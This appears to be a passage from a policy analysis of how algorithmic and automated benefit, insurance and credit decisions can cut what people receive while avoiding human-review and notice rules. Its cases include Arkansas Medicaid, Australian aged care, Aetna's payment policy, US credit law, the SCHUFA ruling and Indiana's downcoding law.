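Arkansas's Medicaid program pays attendants to help disabled and frail people who live at home. Until January 2016, a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of help they should receive. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices* reports that after that the nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but an algorithm used the answers to put the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of beneficiaries, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. They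 all remained in the program, so a count of denials would have missed them.

The state had no figures on the size of the cuts, or on how much other people had gained. Most of the about 100 people who asked Legal Aid for help had been receiving at least 40 hours a week and had lost 20% to 60% of those hours. The plaintiffs in a state lawsuit alleged an average cut of 43%, according to the summary of the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. People who look for a lawyer have probably lost more than most, so these figures likely overstate the typical cut.

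The nurses could not protect anyone from the formula because they no longer had authority to change the hours. Senior officials testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. In one trial, the state's software and the founder of the method produced different results for the same client.

However, Arkansas was not evading a requirement for human review. CMS, the federal Medicaid agency, had approved the new program on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. In 2018 a CMS official told the state that it "may not use nurse discretion" to set hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. Kevin De Liban, a Legal Aid lawyer, replied that federal regulations did not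 require an algorithm and that Arkansas had earlier combined an electronic assessment with nurses' judgment. One clear advantage of a formula is that two people with the same answers get the same hours, whichever nurse visits them.

The courts objected to how the state had explained the change, and did not decide how many hours anyone needed. A federal judge ruled for one beneficiary, Ethel Jacobs, on her complaints about notice, but rejected her claim that the program lacked ascertainable standards (US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016)). In May 2018 a state judge barred the algorithm until the department adopted it properly, because the public notice had not described the change.

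Existing beneficiaries could compare their new hours with their old ones. If they appealed within ten days, they kept the old hours until the hearing, although they would owe the cost if they lost. New applicants had no earlier hours to compare, so one who would have received 45 hours from a nurse might receive 30 from the software and see only an approval.

Cuts of this kind may not save money. The state put the average total cost of serving a beneficiary at about $18,200 at home and $50,100 in a nursing home or other institution. If cutting someone's hours saved $1,700 over the same period, the state would lose money once more than about one in 19 of the people affected moved into an institution as a result.

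### Australia's aged-care algorithm

Australia has used a similar arrangement since November 2025 in Support at Home, its home-care program for older people. An assessor visits and records answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. A "rules-based algorithm", as the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* calls it, then assigns a funding level. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) tells assessors not to use their override to move someone from level 3 to level 4. They may use it to recommend residential care or certain short-term programs.

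The person being assessed doesn't request a particular level, and every level counts as an approval. A law that required human review of denials would therefore not help someone the algorithm placed two levels too low.

The department defends the tool as a consistent and fair way to allocate limited money, and says it built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments. But Taylor Fry, the consultants who reviewed the data from those assessments, took into account that a person might still make the final funding decision. They said it was outside their scope to judge whether the system would work well enough to remove that person. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate hearing was told the government decided, in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, to remove the human override.

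In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and recommended a law that would let officials replace a clinically inappropriate result. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often people received the wrong result.

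Other evidence of harm is suggestive. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests for review have risen nearly sixfold, but that increase doesn't measure how many levels were wrong. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists the tool among several features that are speeding up people's decline and their entry into residential care. The others include co-payments and higher prices, so it is hard to say how much of the harm the algorithm causes.

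The law openly gives the algorithm the final decision, so, as in Arkansas, nobody was hiding a refusal from a reviewer. A parliamentary committee recommended in November that clinicians be able to override the algorithm, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). The government plans a narrower review route for exceptional circumstances from January 2027. Overrides would probably raise levels more often than lower them, because older people and their families have good reason to argue for more. With a fixed budget, that could make other people wait longer.

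### Approving the hospital stay and paying less for it

Health insurers can also cut the payment after treatment. Aetna announced such a policy in 2025 for its Medicare Advantage plans. It would automatically approve emergency and urgent hospital admissions of more than one midnight, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Aetna eases up on controversial MA inpatient payment policy*. But if the patient did not meet a commercial set of criteria called MCG, Aetna would pay only the lower rate for observation, an outpatient category. Aetna postponed the start from 15 November 2025 to 1 January 2026.

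The American Hospital Association (2025) says that Aetna and nearly every other insurer previously denied such stays as medically unnecessary and then usually downgraded them to observation. The hospital might therefore receive about the same initial payment under either approach, but Aetna no longer issued a denial that the hospital could appeal.

That change can save the insurer a lot of money. Suppose an inpatient stay pays $9,000 and observation pays $4,000, so each downgrade saves the insurer $5,000. If hospitals used to win 40% of these disputes, the insurer kept an average of $3,000 per downgrade. If they now contest so few of the lower payments that they recover only 10% of the difference, the insurer keeps $4,500, even though the two payment rates haven't changed.

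The American Hospital Association, which represents the hospitals that would lose money, argues in *AHA Urges Aetna to Rescind Level of Severity Inpatient Payment Policy* that treating the issue purely as one of payment lets Aetna avoid federal rules meant to protect patients from inappropriate denials and downgrades. It adds that hospitals may not know when Aetna has underpaid them, because underpayments lack the standard codes that come with a formal denial. The law firm King & Spalding similarly argues in *Aetna’s New ‘Level of Severity Inpatient Payment Policy’ and the Two-midnight Rule* (2026) that the policy appears to override federal law and may violate state contract law. Under the two-midnight rule, Medicare generally treats a stay as inpatient if the doctor expects it to last past a second midnight.

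Aetna's policy has real advantages. The hospital gets some money at once, the two sides no longer argue about whether the patient should have been admitted, and the hospital bears most of the immediate loss because the patient has already received the care. Aetna could have adopted the policy for these reasons, without wanting to avoid review. But the policy still turns a decision that federal rules treat as adverse into one that Aetna calls an approval. Jefferson Health, a hospital system in Philadelphia, has sued Aetna over the policy in federal court, according to Executive Edge's *Jefferson Health Sues Aetna Over MA 'Downcoding' Policy, Escalating Payer-Provider Payment Disputes*. The evidence in that case may show why Aetna chose it.

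### Loans on worse terms

American credit law has dealt with disguised refusals for decades, although it requires lenders to explain adverse decisions, not to have a person review them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender takes adverse action if it refuses to lend substantially the amount requested or on substantially the terms requested, unless it makes a counteroffer that the borrower accepts.

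Suppose someone asks for $10,000 at 8% interest and the lender offers the money at 14%. Under Regulation B, the borrower is entitled to the lender's reasons only if they turn the offer down. A borrower who accepts pays about $600 more in the first year. This rule treats acceptance as agreement, which is reasonable for people with other offers but less so for people who need the money urgently and may accept almost anything.

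Lenders came to rely heavily on risk-based pricing, in which people with worse credit records pay more. This made commercial sense because a lender that can charge more for risk can approve people it would otherwise refuse. But a mistake in someone's credit file could then raise the price of a loan without causing a refusal, so the borrower might never learn of the mistake.

Congress responded in 2003 by amending the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A lender that uses a credit report must send a notice to borrowers who receive materially worse terms than a substantial proportion of its other customers. Regulators put the requirement into effect in 2011 and gave lenders some simpler ways to comply. A lender may set a cut-off score and notify everyone below it, roughly 60% of its borrowers, or it may send credit scores to all applicants.

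A standard notice costs very little, so it does not matter much if most borrowers receive one. Human review of the same cases would be far more expensive. A lender that approved 100,000 loans would have to review about 60,000 of them, which would cost $3 million at $50 per review.

### Requests that nobody decides

A payer can also return a request as incomplete. Under Regulation B, a lender may respond to an incomplete application with a letter that lists what is missing and sets a deadline. If the applicant doesn't reply in time, the lender has no further duty to notify them and never has to give reasons for a refusal.

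The insurer gains from this mainly because some people give up. At 5% interest, holding on to $1,000 for 60 extra days is worth only about $8. But if one in ten doctors never resubmits a returned request, the insurer saves an average of $100 per returned request without paying for a review. For a claim with k = 0.05, where a denial would save nothing, returning the request is clearly better for the insurer.

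Some requests really are incomplete, and returning one is often kinder than refusing it. An insurer's records could help show which requests were really incomplete. If doctors often resubmit the same documents and the insurer then approves the treatment, it probably had enough information the first time.

Delay also has innocent causes, as in the rushed launch of Medicare's WISeR trial. In Arkansas, a month after the state judge barred the algorithm, the department had 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 people overdue for their annual assessment, because it believed federal rules left it no other way to set hours.

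### Scores from another company

If one company produces a score and another acts on it, each can say that the other made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice faced this problem in a case about the credit bureau SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it told her the score and outlined the method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

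The Court saw that this would leave OQ without protection. SCHUFA would owe her no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked. The Court therefore counted the score itself as a decision where the lender draws strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

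The same reasoning applies to a company whose software predicts that the hip patient needs seven days of rehabilitation. If the insurer's clinicians nearly always authorize the predicted number of days, the prediction is effectively the decision. Calling the seven days an approval would not help the insurer, because Article 22 covers both favorable and adverse decisions.

The Court gave no percentage for "strongly", so it is unclear whether the ruling covers an insurer that departs from the prediction in one case in ten. High agreement does not necessarily mean that clinicians are deferring to the prediction, since they will seldom depart from one that is usually right. The ruling also does not prove that SCHUFA was avoiding the law, because credit bureaus sold scores to lenders long before the GDPR existed, and lenders have ordinary reasons to buy them.

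### Indiana's downcoding law

Indiana has passed one of the more detailed laws against denials disguised as approvals. Insurers downcode a claim, paying it at a lower rate, when they think a doctor has billed for a more expensive service than the patient received. The American Medical Association, the main lobby for American physicians, calls this practice harmful in its *State Advocacy Update* (2026). An insurer could answer that some doctors do overcharge, and that paying the correct rate is not a denial.

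The Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026), which took effect on 1 July 2026, defines downcoding as an insurer's "unilateral alteration" of a service code, or of the payment for it, that results in a lower payment. An insurer may not use an automated tool as the "sole basis to downcode a claim based on medical necessity" unless one of its employees or contractors has reviewed the patient's medical record. The insurer must also give the doctor its specific reason, along with the codes and payment amounts before and after the change, and may not downcode a claim because of the diagnosis alone. Doctors, too, may not submit a claim with an automated tool unless a person has reviewed it.

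Doctors have at least 180 days to appeal, and may appeal similar claims in batches. Batching may do more good than the human review. Suppose an insurer takes $40 off each of 200 office visits, and a doctor who appealed would win half the time. A separate appeal would recover $20 on average, so it isn't worth filing if it costs $25 in staff time. A single batch appeal that costs $500 would recover an average of $4,000.

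The human-review requirement has several gaps:

- The reviewer doesn't have to be a clinician.
- An insurer can say that it cut the payment because the record did not support the code, and that medical necessity had nothing to do with it. If that argument succeeds, no person has to look at the record.
- A contract may require the hospital to follow the insurer's payment policies, which would let the insurer argue that a lower rate is not "unilateral".
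- The chapter excludes Medicaid, and federal law probably keeps it from applying to Medicare Advantage and self-funded employer plans. Aetna's policy would therefore escape it.

Wording published by the Illinois General Assembly would forbid insurers to use automated tools for any downcoding, which would close the gap over medical necessity. The wording excludes self-insured employer plans.

The Indiana act also shortens the time insurers have to reclaim an overpayment from two years to 180 days, except where a court has found fraud. This makes wrongful approvals more expensive for insurers, because they have less time to correct them. They may respond by checking more claims before paying, including some that software would otherwise have approved immediately.

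### What "delay" and "modify" leave out

California's ban on software that would "deny, delay, or modify" care covers cuts made before treatment, which Indiana's law does not cover. But the ban applies to changes to health care services, so an insurer that pays for all fourteen of the hip patient's days at a lower rate can argue that it has modified only the payment.

"Delay" is useful mainly because California sets deadlines, but the deadline may never begin for a request returned as incomplete. The legislature could require a person to confirm that the missing document is necessary, or treat a returned request as a refusal if nobody resubmits it within, say, thirty days. Either change would require human review of some requests that the doctor had abandoned for good reasons.

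### Less than what?

A broader definition would treat a decision as adverse if it is worth less than the request. This is close to the German rule that lets insurers skip human involvement when they grant a claim in full. The definition would cover reduced hours, shorter stays and higher interest rates, whatever the payer calls the decision. But the request is only one possible baseline, and each alternative also misses some cases.

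| The decision is adverse if the person gets less than... | What this covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| they requested | seven days instead of fourteen | programs where people don't request an amount, as in Australia |
| they had before | the cuts to existing beneficiaries in Arkansas | new applicants |
| similar people get | a loan at an unusually high rate | a cut that affects everyone equally |
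| they would have got without the score | a premium raised because of a credit report | bad results that have nothing to do with the score |

In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), a case about people buying car insurance for the first time, the US Supreme Court held that an insurer takes adverse action if it charges a new customer more than it would have charged without looking at their credit report.

Defining a denial by what was requested would add a manageable number of reviews in prior authorization. About 27% of the 4.1 million refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2024 were partial. Reviewing these as well as the full refusals would add about 1.1 million reviews, an increase of 37%. At $50 each, the added reviews would cost $55 million, or about a dollar for every request these insurers decided that year.

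The same definition would not work for bills submitted after treatment. Hospitals usually bill at list prices, and insurers pay much lower negotiated rates, so nearly every hospital bill would count as a partial refusal. The law would have to compare the payment with the negotiated rate for the service the hospital provided.

Reviewing small cuts is also poor value if the aim is only to correct mistakes. If reviewers correct 40% of errors, as in the illustration based on *Mathews*, a $50 review of a $300 cut pays for itself only when more than about 42% of the cuts are wrong. The better reason to require review is to discourage insurers from making unjustified cuts. If a legislature exempted small cuts to save money, an insurer could keep every cut just below the limit. For example, if cuts under 5% were exempt, an insurer could take $49 from each of a million $1,000 claims and save $49 million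 without any review. Random audits could detect that pattern more cheaply than reviewing every claim.

Requiring review of partial approvals could also make some insurers less willing to compromise. Suppose k is 0.20 for both full denials and $300 cuts, and each needs a $50 review. A denial then saves the insurer $150 on average and a cut saves only $10, so an insurer that used to pay $700 has a reason to deny the claim outright. Claimants would receive $800 on average instead of $700, but one in five would get nothing, and the others would have to wait.

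Defining a denial by comparison with the request doesn't help when people trim their own requests. A surgeon who has learned that this insurer never authorizes more than seven days may ask for only seven, which the software will approve immediately and the insurer will record as approved in full. Conversely, a surgeon who expects the insurer to cut every request in half may ask for 28 days to get fourteen, and a clinician will have to review a "refusal" that gave the patient everything they needed.

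The credit rules partly address trimmed requests. A lender generally need not send a risk-based pricing notice to someone who asked for particular terms and received them, unless the lender chose those terms after seeing the person's credit report. An insurance law could likewise treat a seven-day request as a partial approval if the insurer's staff or online form had proposed the seven days. Such a law would not cover a surgeon who, years ago, stopped asking for fourteen days. To find those cases, a regulator would have to compare what the same surgeon requests from different insurers for similar patients, or have independent physicians who haven't seen the request judge how many days each patient needed.
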